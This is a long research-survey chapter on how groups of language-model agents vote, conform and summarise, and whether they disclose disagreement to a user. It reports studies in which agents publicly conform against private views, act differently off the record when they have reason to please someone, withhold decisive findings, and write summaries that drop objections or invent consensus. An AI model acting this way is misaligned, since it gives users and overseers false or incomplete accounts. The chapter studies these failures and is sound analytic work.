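The exact grouping matters less than whether the group is divided at all. Fifteen members who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer about 76.2% of the time whether they form five groups of three or three groups of five, compared with 78.7% if they vote directly. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, also found in simulations of animal groups that dividing a group at all reduced accuracy more than any later change in the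 number of subgroups. The worst division was into about √N subgroups of √N members each, where N is the size of the whole group. Böttcher and Kernell have since proved this for large groups.

A developer may accept this drawback because a direct vote is impractical. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) shows that a program that can read every member's message can always do at least as well as one that reads summaries of them. But a language model with room for 100,000 tokens can read at most 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each at once, so a group of 500 agents would need shorter messages or another level.

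### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The usual reason for expecting a group to beat its members is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is right. If they decide independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of picking the right one, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty. Böttcher and Kernell point out that the theorem also assumes that everyone votes, and votes directly. Nesting makes the voting indirect, which reduces the group's reliability modestly, and far less than a loss of independence does.

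A standard formula shows how much. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of only 0.1, who are worth about ten.

The formula measures how much the overall vote varies by chance, which is not quite the same as accuracy. *Odds Law* also proves that a large enough majority is still almost always right if the shared influences never make the voters more likely to be wrong than right. Extra votes can't correct the result on questions that mislead most of the voters at once.

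A vote among many copies of one model settles on the answer that the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, as it is for many questions, adding copies makes the group more reliably wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested groups of up to 30 copies of the same model, using 13 fairly small models. On a set of school maths problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one copy in 30 was right 54.4% of the time. Voting closed almost none of that gap. Averaging numerical estimates didn't help much either, because about 87% of the squared error was common to all copies of a model.

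These models had to answer before giving their reasoning, so their scores probably understate their ability. When five copies could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on the maths problems rose to 61.9%. But the improvement was the same with one other copy as with 29, so it probably came mostly from the chance to reconsider.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the underlying judgments behind the votes. For repeated samples of one model the median was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one. For models from different families it was still about 0.6. In the simplest version of their theory, an unlimited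 number of voters, each right with a chance of p, would still be wrong with a chance of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, that comes to about 14%. An infinite committee would remove less than a third of a single voter's errors.

Mixing models therefore helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula above the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the main set of questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions out of 1,000, compared with fewer than one expected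 if their errors were independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human readers, so some of these questions may have no clear answer.

The same pattern appears on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that were each right about 82% of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and their majority vote was right less often than the 91% predicted by the formula for groups of three.

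A developer may still have reason to use several models. In Kohli's tests, the best model in a panel varied between sets of questions, so it may be hard to pick in advance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed group of five models beat all its members at numerical estimates. But better models alone may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

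Conversation can add to the correlation between members' errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. A submind whose members share a model and confer before voting is at risk of both.

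In a nested group, shared errors weaken every level. Liu and colleagues calculate that when members are only slightly better than chance and their errors are independent, each level of three-member groups multiplies their advantage over a coin toss by 1.5. If the correlation between errors is 0.6, about the middle of the range in the prediction-market test, each level multiplies it by only 1.2. Misunderstandings between levels reduce the gain further. At that correlation, the gain disappears if one vote in twelve is received as its opposite, and a deep enough hierarchy ends up no better than a coin toss. With independent errors, the gain disappears at one vote in six.

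### When subgroups help

Kao and Couzin argue that dividing a group can make it more accurate when errors are correlated. In their model, each animal can follow its own observation, which is right 65% of the time, or a signal that all of them share, which is right half the time. It has a 60% chance of following its own observation. In a large group, the animals that follow the shared signal vote as a bloc and usually decide the outcome. Subgroups weaken the bloc because they discard some of the votes.

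Dividing a large group into subgroups can make its votes more accurate, but a smaller group can do better still. On Kao and Couzin's numbers, 51 animals voting directly are right about 53% of the time, and the best division into subgroups raises this to about 58%. One animal alone would be right 59% of the time, and five voting directly would be right about 62% of the time. Animals may have other reasons to stay in a large group, such as protection from predators, but a developer whose agents share a misleading source could run just five of them, which would also cost less.

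Subgroups are more useful to a developer who knows which agents think alike. Suppose nine agents are each right 60% of the time. Five are copies of one model and always vote the same way, and the other four are independent. In a direct vote the copies always win, so the group is right 60% of the time. If the copies form a subgroup with a single vote, the result depends on five independent votes, and accuracy rises to 68.3%.

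The wrong grouping has the opposite effect. If four of the nine agents are copies and the other five are independent, a direct vote is right about 62.5% of the time. If a developer spreads the copies out for balance, putting two in each of two groups of three, the copies control both groups and therefore every result, so accuracy falls back to 60%.

According to Böttcher and Kernell, nesting can also help when some groups of voters are less likely to vote than others and differ from them in how often they are right. A nested vote can then represent the whole electorate better than a direct one. For example, slow but careful agents might often miss the vote under Leeds and Gasper's 30-second limit. If they form a subgroup, any member that finishes in time can vote for all of them.

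### Counting one view twice

All these calculations assume that each agent appears only once. Leeds and Gasper suggest that a submind could belong to several forums at once. The rule of one vote per submind then holds in each forum but not in the structure as a whole.

Suppose one agent, X, sits in two of three groups of three, so that eight agents fill nine seats. If the others vote at random, X is decisive half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for each agent if nine different agents filled the seats. Each member of the group without X is decisive just under 19% of the time, down from 25%. X needs only one ally in each of its two groups, so three of the eight agents can pass a motion. The participants at the top would see two groups in agreement, with no reason to suspect that the same agent had decided both votes. Ben's double role in Cedar's conversation caused the same problem,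 but here no one can see it.

Evidence can also be double-counted, even if no agent is. If an agent in forum 3 and another in forum 4 have read the same faulty brochure about heat pumps, F and H may each report that the house is suitable. The other members of forum 2 could mistake the two reports for independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues note that extra connections between agents are valuable mainly when they add independent checks or make messages more reliable, not when they carry the same information by another route.

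Leeds and Gasper let a facilitator require the members of a forum to disclose their program code to each other, to prevent collusion. This would expose two copies of an agent in the same forum, but not one copy in forum 3 and another in forum 4. To catch copies in different forums, each group would have to send up a list of its members and their sources with its vote.

The drawing also includes an optional link from forum 4 back to forum 1. Leeds and Gasper do not specify exactly what passes along it. If the link gives forum 4 its own seat in forum 1, L and M vote there directly as well as through H and A. Forum 1 then has five votes, and the nominal shares of L and M rise from 1/32 to 1/8 each.

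If the link instead carries forum 1's decision down to forum 4, the group can mistake its own earlier opinion for new support. Suppose that forum 1 splits two to two on the heat pump, with B and C in favour and A and D against, and that a coin toss decides in favour. L and M had both been against, but they see the decision and defer to it. H therefore changes its vote, which turns a tie in forum 2 into three to one in favour, and so A changes its vote too. When forum 1 votes again, the result is three to one in favour, even though the change came from the coin toss and no agent has learned anything about the house.

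Leeds and Gasper compare such a loop to "an echo chamber", though they mean it as a feature that can prompt members to reconsider. Reconsidering can help, as it did for the agents that revised their maths answers. The danger is in treating the returning decision as another opinion. The facilitator could avoid this by labelling it as the group's own earlier answer and showing how close the vote was, so that L and M would know they were deferring to the result of a coin toss.

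## How disagreement disappears inside the group

L and M stopped objecting to the heat pump because they deferred to a coin toss, though nobody had given them a reason to drop the objection. A group can lose a dissenting view in several other ways, some of them healthy, but Ana reads the same confident sentence in every case.

### Four fates of a dissenting view

Suppose again that one of Cedar's agents thinks the house has too little insulation. The others may persuade it with good reasons, which resolves the disagreement. They may fail to convince it and outvote it. The agent may go along with them without being persuaded and keep its objection to itself. Or it may state its objection clearly, but whoever writes the reply may edit it out.

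| Fate | What the member does | Sign in a full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Changes its mind for a reason | It names the fact or argument that convinced it, and keeps to the new view when the subject comes up again |
| Outvoted | Keeps its view and loses | Its last message or vote still disagrees |
| Withheld | Goes along unconvinced | It switches without giving a new reason, or leaves no sign if it never spoke up |
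| Edited out | States its view | The transcript contains an objection that the reply omits |

The same view can be lost in two of these ways. Cedar's other agents outvoted the fourth, but the reply could still have mentioned its objection about the insulation, so whoever wrote the reply also edited the objection out.

Anyone who has the votes, the transcript and the reply can find views that the group outvoted or edited out. Telling a resolved disagreement from a withheld one is much harder, because a language model that goes along with the majority can easily write a plausible reason for changing its mind. A doubt that a member never voiced doesn't appear in the transcript. Ana, who has only the reply, can't tell whether any disagreement was outvoted, edited out, resolved or withheld.

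### Persuaded or just going along

A member that changes its answer may not have been influenced by the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions separately, then studied about a thousand on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed.

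They also showed each copy what the others had answered, but not why. In 29% of the cases where a copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it now switched to another copy's answer, without having seen any argument for it. The other copies' answers are still some evidence, and switching helped slightly more often than it did harm. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

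Copies did no better when arguments persuaded them to switch. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer after seeing only the others' answers but changed it after reading their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 introduced one. Agents can therefore settle on a wrong answer even when they exchange reasons, and a transcript that gives an argument for every switch is only weak evidence that the switches were correct.

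Asking each member in private is the obvious way to find withheld dissent. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private opinion against a policy, such as a full return to the office, and let the group discuss it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents said something neutral or favourable in public. The instructions had encouraged this by telling the agents that they wanted to fit in and that most of the others seemed to agree with the policy. Without either hint, 52% to 92% still conformed.

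YS then added a message from a speaker who openly opposed the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same. With seven of the eight models, opposition rose markedly in at most 26% of the discussions, and with one model it never did. One outspoken member may therefore do little to bring out the others' doubts. However, these agents got their opinions from a prompt, and an agent that concluded on its own that a house needs insulation might defend that view harder.

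Agents can also say different things in public and in private even when nobody has told them to conform. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah, 2026) varied only the social setting of a debate. When an agent had a reason to please the other participant, such as a sponsor, its public decision differed from its off-the-record one about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% in neutral settings. Some agents mentioned the risk to their careers in their off-the-record answers.

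Private questions can come too late to reveal disagreement, though. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) describes an experiment that asked agents private questions between rounds of discussion. An agent may publicly give the wrong answer while believing the right one, then read several more messages before anyone asks what it thinks. If those messages have changed its mind, its public statement will look sincere.

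### A premise that outlasts the answer

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) avoided that delay by examining the model's internal activity at the moment the agent answered. Ni and Zou used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to get from the church to Spain, but nobody needs to mention Spain. Ni and Zou call this unstated link the bridge.

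Ni and Zou tested four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, on questions that each model had answered correctly by itself. An agent first answered alone. Then scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again. When three participants opposed the agent, it gave in 8%, 25%, 39% or 90% of the time, depending on the model. A single opponent rarely changed any model's answer. Agents hardly ever gave in on questions about capitals, and most of the cases where they gave in involved questions about people's birthplaces or universities.

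Ni and Zou tested whether an agent that said "Rome" was still using "Spain" internally. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the numbers in a given layer tend to affect the model's later output and ranks the words those numbers make most likely. If "Spain" ranked among the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more tokens, they counted the bridge as present. They did the same for a bridge unrelated to the conversation, to measure how often a word would rank that high by chance. They chose the layers and wrote down their predictions before collecting the test data.

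A second version replaced the agent's earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)", so that the agent could not read what it had said. The table shows how often agents gave in and, for those that did, how many percentage points more often the original bridge was present than the unrelated one.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Bridge present | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge present |
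|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

When the agents could see their earlier answer, three of the four models still represented the original bridge to some extent while giving the majority's answer. All four did when the earlier answer was hidden, so the agents must have worked out the bridge again from the question rather than copying it.

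Hiding the answer also made three models give in more often, and Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%. A developer who removes members' earlier answers from their context to save space could make a group agree when it would otherwise have argued.

The represented bridge does not show that these agents secretly believed the answer was Madrid. A question about the Sagrada Família may lead any system that knows the church to represent Spain, whatever the system then concludes. In three of the models, agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the majority's answer, the equivalent of Italy in this example, more on average than chance would explain. If each represented bridge were a belief, some of these agents would presumably hold two incompatible beliefs.

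There would be a stronger reason to call something a belief if it guided what the agent does. Ni and Zou tested this by pushing the model's activity towards the original bridge. In agents that had given in, this restored the original answer 41% of the time with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger one. Pushing towards an unrelated bridge did so 8% and 9% of the time. With Gemma and Llama, pushing towards the original bridge had no effect. The researchers chose the most effective strength of push after seeing the results, so even the Qwen figures need repeating.

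Finding the bridge is some evidence that dissent survives, but failing to find it doesn't show that the others persuaded the agent. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer, the bridge almost disappeared in three models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents. An agent that knows what it has to say may not work out its own answer.

### When a correct minority can recover

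Withheld dissent does most damage when the dissenters are right and the majority is wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, set out to explain why discussion rescues some groups in this position and not others. Their mathematical model combines four behaviours that earlier studies had reported:

- An agent that privately disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with a chance of c. This is withholding.
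- An agent that has done so then adopts that answer privately, with a chance of a. This is internalisation.
- An agent that states its own view may reconsider it when others disagree. The chance is ρ if everyone disagrees, and proportionally less if only some do.
- An agent that reconsiders arrives at the right answer with a chance of r.

Suppose almost everyone is wrong and only a small minority is right. In each round, a share c × a of the minority says what the majority says and comes to accept it. The remaining 1 − c speak up. Each of them converts ρr wrong agents on average, but has a chance of ρ(1 − r) of being talked out of its own view. The difference is γ = ρ(2r − 1), which the researchers call the net correction rate. From one round to the next, the size of the minority is multiplied by

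1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this number is above 1, which is the case when c is below the critical value

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, for example, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by 16% in a round, and discussion can eventually overturn the wrong majority. If they withhold 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17%, and the group settles on the wrong answer. If agents never internalised what they said, a correct minority could recover unless agents always withheld. If reconsidering were no better than guessing, a correct minority could not recover even if everyone spoke freely. The threshold exists only when each agent sees at least three others, as Cedar's four agents do.

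To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for two answers in every round, one for the group and one, requested separately, that they promised to show to nobody. An agent had an opportunity to dissent whenever its previous private answer differed from the majority's. If it then gave the group the majority's answer, the researchers counted this as withholding. If its new private answer also matched the majority's, they counted it as internalisation too. They estimated γ from how often agents facing disagreement moved from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

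By this count, an agent that changes its mind after reading convincing new evidence is also "withholding". That probably happened often. With models that reason at length before answering, the available evidence supported the majority in most of the counted rounds, and the private answer had changed too. The measured rate therefore includes both withheld dissent and resolved disagreement.

The researchers tested nine models on a hiring task. Five agents had to pick the candidate with more positive findings, but the findings known to all five favoured the weaker candidate. As the mathematical model predicts, discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate was above its critical value. The same pattern appeared on two of three other problem sets, but was unclear on the third, which required agents to piece together facts from several documents.

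Agents told that a lone correct dissent was "worth more to this team than agreement" withheld less, and gained more from discussion, than agents warned that contradicting the group was costly. Developers can easily change such an instruction, but many probably write one more favorable to agreement without thinking about it.

Turning off the models' reasoning also increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it, though one model allowed only a reduction. This suggests that a model that reasons well alone can make a poor member of a group. With less reasoning, agents didn't consistently withhold less, but most of them internalised less, so they kept their own answers in private and could still act on them later. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and keep back those that pointed the group to the right answer.

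In a further test, the software controlled what each agent said in public. When it replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it made every private answer public, the gain rose for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already said in public what they said in private, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal. Before urging agents to be candid, a developer should check whether they are holding anything back.

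### Lost in the write-up

When one model writes the group's reply, it can leave out what another member said, even if that member never changed its position. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives two examples. In one, an agent specified how long a company should keep its raw data and how it should disguise personal details. A second agent combined this with the work of two others into a plan that covered the hardware and software but left out both requirements. In the other, an agent marked a rule about approved software sources as a "Critical Security Constraint", but the final configuration didn't include it. Both omissions are easy to spot in the logs, but a customer would have had no reason to suspect them.

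The instructions for the model that writes the group's answer can encourage it to leave out disagreements. *MAVEN* (2026) prompts a model to write a single "consensus draft" and to handle contradictions either by stating them objectively or by choosing the side with stronger evidence. Either choice follows the prompt, so whether readers learn of a disagreement may depend on chance.

*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) measured how far summaries can depart from the debates they describe. The study simulated a crisis committee with a fixed budget and had a language model summarize its debates, using a prompt that pressed for consensus and offered no way to report that there was none. A stronger model compared every sentence of the summaries with the debate and its source material, and found support for only 29% of sentences after debates with severe conflict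 and 18% after milder ones. In a small study with 33 readers, two thirds found these summaries more fluent and diplomatic than versions that had been checked against the record.

Those percentages probably exaggerate the problem. The checker counted a sentence as supported only if the record supported it directly, a standard that a reasonable recommendation might not meet, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones. Support was also lower when the conflict was milder, so the missing support can't all be due to hidden disagreement. But if less than a third of a summary has clear support, it is poor evidence of what a committee concluded.

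Some systems ask a judge model to pick one of the members' answers rather than write a new one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on maths problems. When only a minority of agents had the right answer, the judge picked it in 6.7% of cases on school problems and 72.7% on harder competition problems. A majority vote would never have picked it. But when the majority was right, the judge overruled it in 10% of cases on school problems and 17% on competition problems. Overall, judging was about as accurate as voting.

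Yang and colleagues' own method for judging answers finds the step where the agents' arguments diverge and compares the reasoning from there, instead of weighing whole answers. On the school problems, it picked the minority's answer in 65% of the cases where the minority was right, and kept 97% of the majority's right answers. So groups could lose fewer correct minority answers, at least where someone can check each step of the reasoning.

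A judge can also wait too long to end a debate. In a case from *Meta-Moderator* (2026), the right answer, B, had already come up when one agent argued that none of the options quite fitted and then chose C. The moderator let the debate continue and then chose C as well. A moderator trained to recognise when to stop ended the same debate earlier and chose B.

It is unclear whether a group does better by blending its members' answers or by choosing among them. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) finds that choosing is much better, because blending weakens an outstanding answer. But *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports that the best summarising models beat a majority vote on two sets of questions with many possible answers, apparently because they could use the members' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Both findings can be right, since a good summariser may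 beat a majority vote and still do worse than a careful choice.

Even a perfect summariser can't restore facts that the members have stopped mentioning. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts about ethical dilemmas and news stories among several agents and tracked which ones they still mentioned as the discussion went on. After three rounds, agents on GPT-4.1 mentioned only 27% to 47% of the facts that mattered most to the question, compared with 62% to 78% for agents on Gemini 3 and 70% to 78% for those on Qwen 3.5. Meanwhile, the agents' positions grew more alike. A summariser that read only the last round would therefore report that the group agreed and miss many of the facts that had once divided it.

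### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also go wrong because no member knows enough to disagree. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985, and a 2012 review of later studies found that groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one person knows. Groups with a hidden profile are also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

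*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has well-stocked hotels, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

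Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has stopped the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so people should go to North Hill, which they can still reach by road. But no single fact gives the agent that holds it much reason to object. A truck near a tunnel is a minor detail to an agent that hasn't heard about the fire. If all four agents recommend East Town, each will be sincere, and even asking each one privately would reveal no disagreement.

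Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 problems of this kind. Agents that each held part of the information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all of it was right 80.7% of the time. People have the same difficulty. On three of the problems, groups of people improved from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after, but people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%.

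The agents failed mostly at sharing facts rather than at combining them. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the software made each agent reveal everything it knew in its first message. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 17.3% and 98.2%. An additional agent that summarised the discussion after each round could repeat only what the others had said. Adding it raised accuracy to 71.3% for Gemini but only 24.1% for GPT-4.1.

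Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Telling one agent out of four to play the dissenter roughly doubled the group's accuracy with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more reliable method was to have every agent share one or two relevant facts, and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, before the group voted. This brought accuracy to between 73% and 80% for all three models tested.

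These were 2025 models, and newer ones may share more. Mansuri and colleagues used the same problems in 2026 and found large gains from discussion. But in their own hiring task, which is also a hidden profile, the newer reasoning models still withheld decisive findings.

Cedar could easily face this problem. One agent may have read the builder's report, another the heating bills and a third the manufacturer's guidance. The three documents might show that the heat pump is unsuitable only when read together.

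### When lost dissent is error

A group that always sided with its dissenters would usually be wrong, at least on questions with a known answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates among three agents on 1,754 questions. The agents split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter.

Agreement is often a sign that a discussion has worked. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority on logic problems ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Ni and Zou let copies of each of four models debate freely. After the first exchange, they compared a vote based on what the agents said with one based on the answers their internal activity seemed to favour. The vote based on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four models, so better access to the agents' hidden views did not make the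 groups more accurate.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority's first answer with the group's final one in real debates on six sets of questions. Groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right about a third of the time, while those that started with a right majority went wrong about 9% of the time. But a correct minority failed to change the result in 13.5% of all debates and succeeded in only 5.8%.

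The effect of discussion depended on the subject. On medical questions, more than half of all debates turned a wrong majority into a right one. On ethical questions, discussion changed answers from right to wrong almost four times as often as from wrong to right, and correct minorities lost in 29% of debates. Dissenters may have less evidence to prove the others wrong in an ethical argument, which would make the size of the majority matter more.

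An objection can be worth hearing even if it is probably wrong. If Cedar's lone objectors were right a quarter of the time, the group would be sensible to recommend the heat pump despite the fourth agent's objection. Ana would also be sensible to pay for an insulation survey first, because it costs far less than a heat pump, but only if she knew that an agent had objected.

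## What the group should disclose about its disagreement

Ana can act on the fourth agent's objection only if Cedar tells her about it. Whether Cedar should tell her depends partly on how much a listener can learn from knowing that a group was divided. In a simple case, that amount can be calculated.

### What a bare reply conceals

Suppose Ana asks a group of five agents a yes-or-no question, and yes and no are equally likely to be right before she hears the answer. Each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the group gives the majority's answer.

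The chance that five agents are all right is 0.6⁵, and the chance that they are all wrong is 0.4⁵. If all five say yes, the odds in favour of yes are 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If one agent says no, its vote cancels one of the others and the odds fall to 0.6³ to 0.4³. If two say no, only one yes vote remains and the odds are 0.6 to 0.4.

| What Ana knows | How often it happens | Chance that the reply is right | The same chance if the agents share half their judgments |
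|---|---|---|---|
| The vote was 5–0 | 8.8% | 88% | 62% |
| The vote was 4–1 | 33.6% | 77% | 77% |
| The vote was 3–2 | 57.6% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the reply | Always | 68% | 64% |

A listener who hears only "yes" can give the answer a 68% chance of being right, which is the average over the three kinds of vote. That is much too low after a unanimous vote and too high after a vote of three to two. A three-to-two vote is the most common kind, and it is no better evidence than one agent's opinion.

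Whether this matters to Ana depends on how sure she needs to be. If she would buy a heat pump only when a yes had at least a 75% chance of being right, a bare yes would never be enough. If she knew the vote, she could act after 5–0 and 4–1, which is 42% of the time, and she would be right in 79% of those cases. If she needed only 65%, a bare yes would always persuade her, even though the true chance is usually 60%. If she needed only 55%, knowing the vote would not change her decision.

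Correlated errors weaken these figures, and they can weaken the figure for a unanimous vote most. In the last column, all five agents repeat one shared judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. The shared judgment is right 60% of the time. This gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range that researchers have measured between different models. A unanimous yes is then right only 62% of the time. A 4–1 vote is still right 77% of the time, because the split shows that the agents were not all repeating the same judgment. So in this model Ana should trust a group with one dissenter more than a unanimous one. With real agents, a shared influence may sway four and miss the fifth, which would lower the 4–1 figure too.

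### The argument for disclosure

The case for telling Ana about the split has four premises:

1. Listeners decide how far to trust a reply by what they are told about it.
2. A bare reply reads the same whether the group was united or split.
3. The split bears on how likely the reply is to be right.
4. Reporting the split is cheap.

If all four are true, a group that doesn't disclose its disagreements leads people to trust some replies too much and others too little, which it could easily avoid.

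Only the second premise is close to being true by definition, and even there a group can hedge its wording. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, a moderator decided the answer when the agents failed to agree. The researchers prompted it to end with only the final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A reader who saw a low score would know to be cautious, but not whether the agents had disagreed or had all been unsure.

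### Whether a split predicts mistakes

The third premise holds in the arithmetic, but real agents are not independent or equally reliable on every question. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested the premise on 2,750 questions with known answers. Five agents, all running Qwen3.5-27B, answered each question separately. Their instructions gave them different reasoning styles, and one had to play devil's advocate. They disagreed on 59% of the questions.

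Jiang's system, DiscoUQ, uses the nature of a disagreement to predict whether the majority is right. For each question that splits the agents, the model scores the five arguments on how far the two sides rely on the same evidence, whether the minority adds anything new, how strong the minority's argument is, how sure the majority sounds, how complex the reasoning is, and at what stage the two sides diverge. A standard statistical method then combines these scores with the share of the vote.

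The table compares DiscoUQ with the vote share alone. The ranking score is the chance that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a method assigns and how often the answers are right.

| Questions | Ranking, vote share | Ranking, DiscoUQ | Calibration error, vote share | Calibration error, DiscoUQ |
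|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several steps) | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.095 | 0.008 |
| MMLU (logic, philosophy and medicine) | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.084 | 0.036 |

A plain vote count is clearly informative, though much less so on StrategyQA than elsewhere. DiscoUQ ranks answers a little better on average and is much better calibrated. It ranks them worse on ARC-Challenge, where the agents were right 96% of the time, so there were few mistakes to learn from.

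The most useful result doesn't show up in the averages. On 252 of the MMLU questions, fewer than four of the five agents agreed, so a vote count would treat these questions as almost equally doubtful. But the majority was right 84.6% of the time where DiscoUQ's confidence was high and 17.9% where it was low. The reasons behind a split can therefore matter more than its size. If Cedar's fourth agent has read something about the insulation that the others haven't, its lone objection deserves more weight than it would if they had all read the same evidence.

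Disagreement may also be more informative when it is between different models. When Jiang replaced two of the five agents with a smaller model from another developer, the group disagreed less often on TruthfulQA, but the ranking score of the vote share rose from 0.798 to 0.881.

All these questions had a fixed set of possible answers, and DiscoUQ must be trained on questions with known answers. It did equally well on average when Jiang trained it on three of the question sets and tested it on the fourth, so a developer might not need new training data for every subject. But nobody has shown that it works on open-ended advice like Cedar's.

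Questions of value may have no right answer to predict. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports 120 simulated policy debates in which agents represented different values. Agents running on different models agreed less often than agents sharing one, and the paper treats the extra agreement as an artefact of the shared model. A percentage won't help Ana if Cedar splits because three agents care most about running costs and one cares most about noise. She needs to know what they disagreed about, because she may also care most about noise.

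### How listeners respond

Early evidence suggested that it hardly matters whether a group of agents appears as one speaker or several. *Different but Equal* (Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues, 2018) tested a Brazilian system in which four chatbots gave advice on savings and bonds. Some participants saw each chatbot under its own name. For the others, the researchers changed only the display, so that every message seemed to come from a single adviser.

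The 69 people who finished the first study chose similar investments and reported similar trust in both versions. But 47% of their questions to the four named experts were about the three products on offer, compared with 36% of their questions to the single adviser. Each chatbot mostly discussed its own product, so the participants had little disagreement to notice, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

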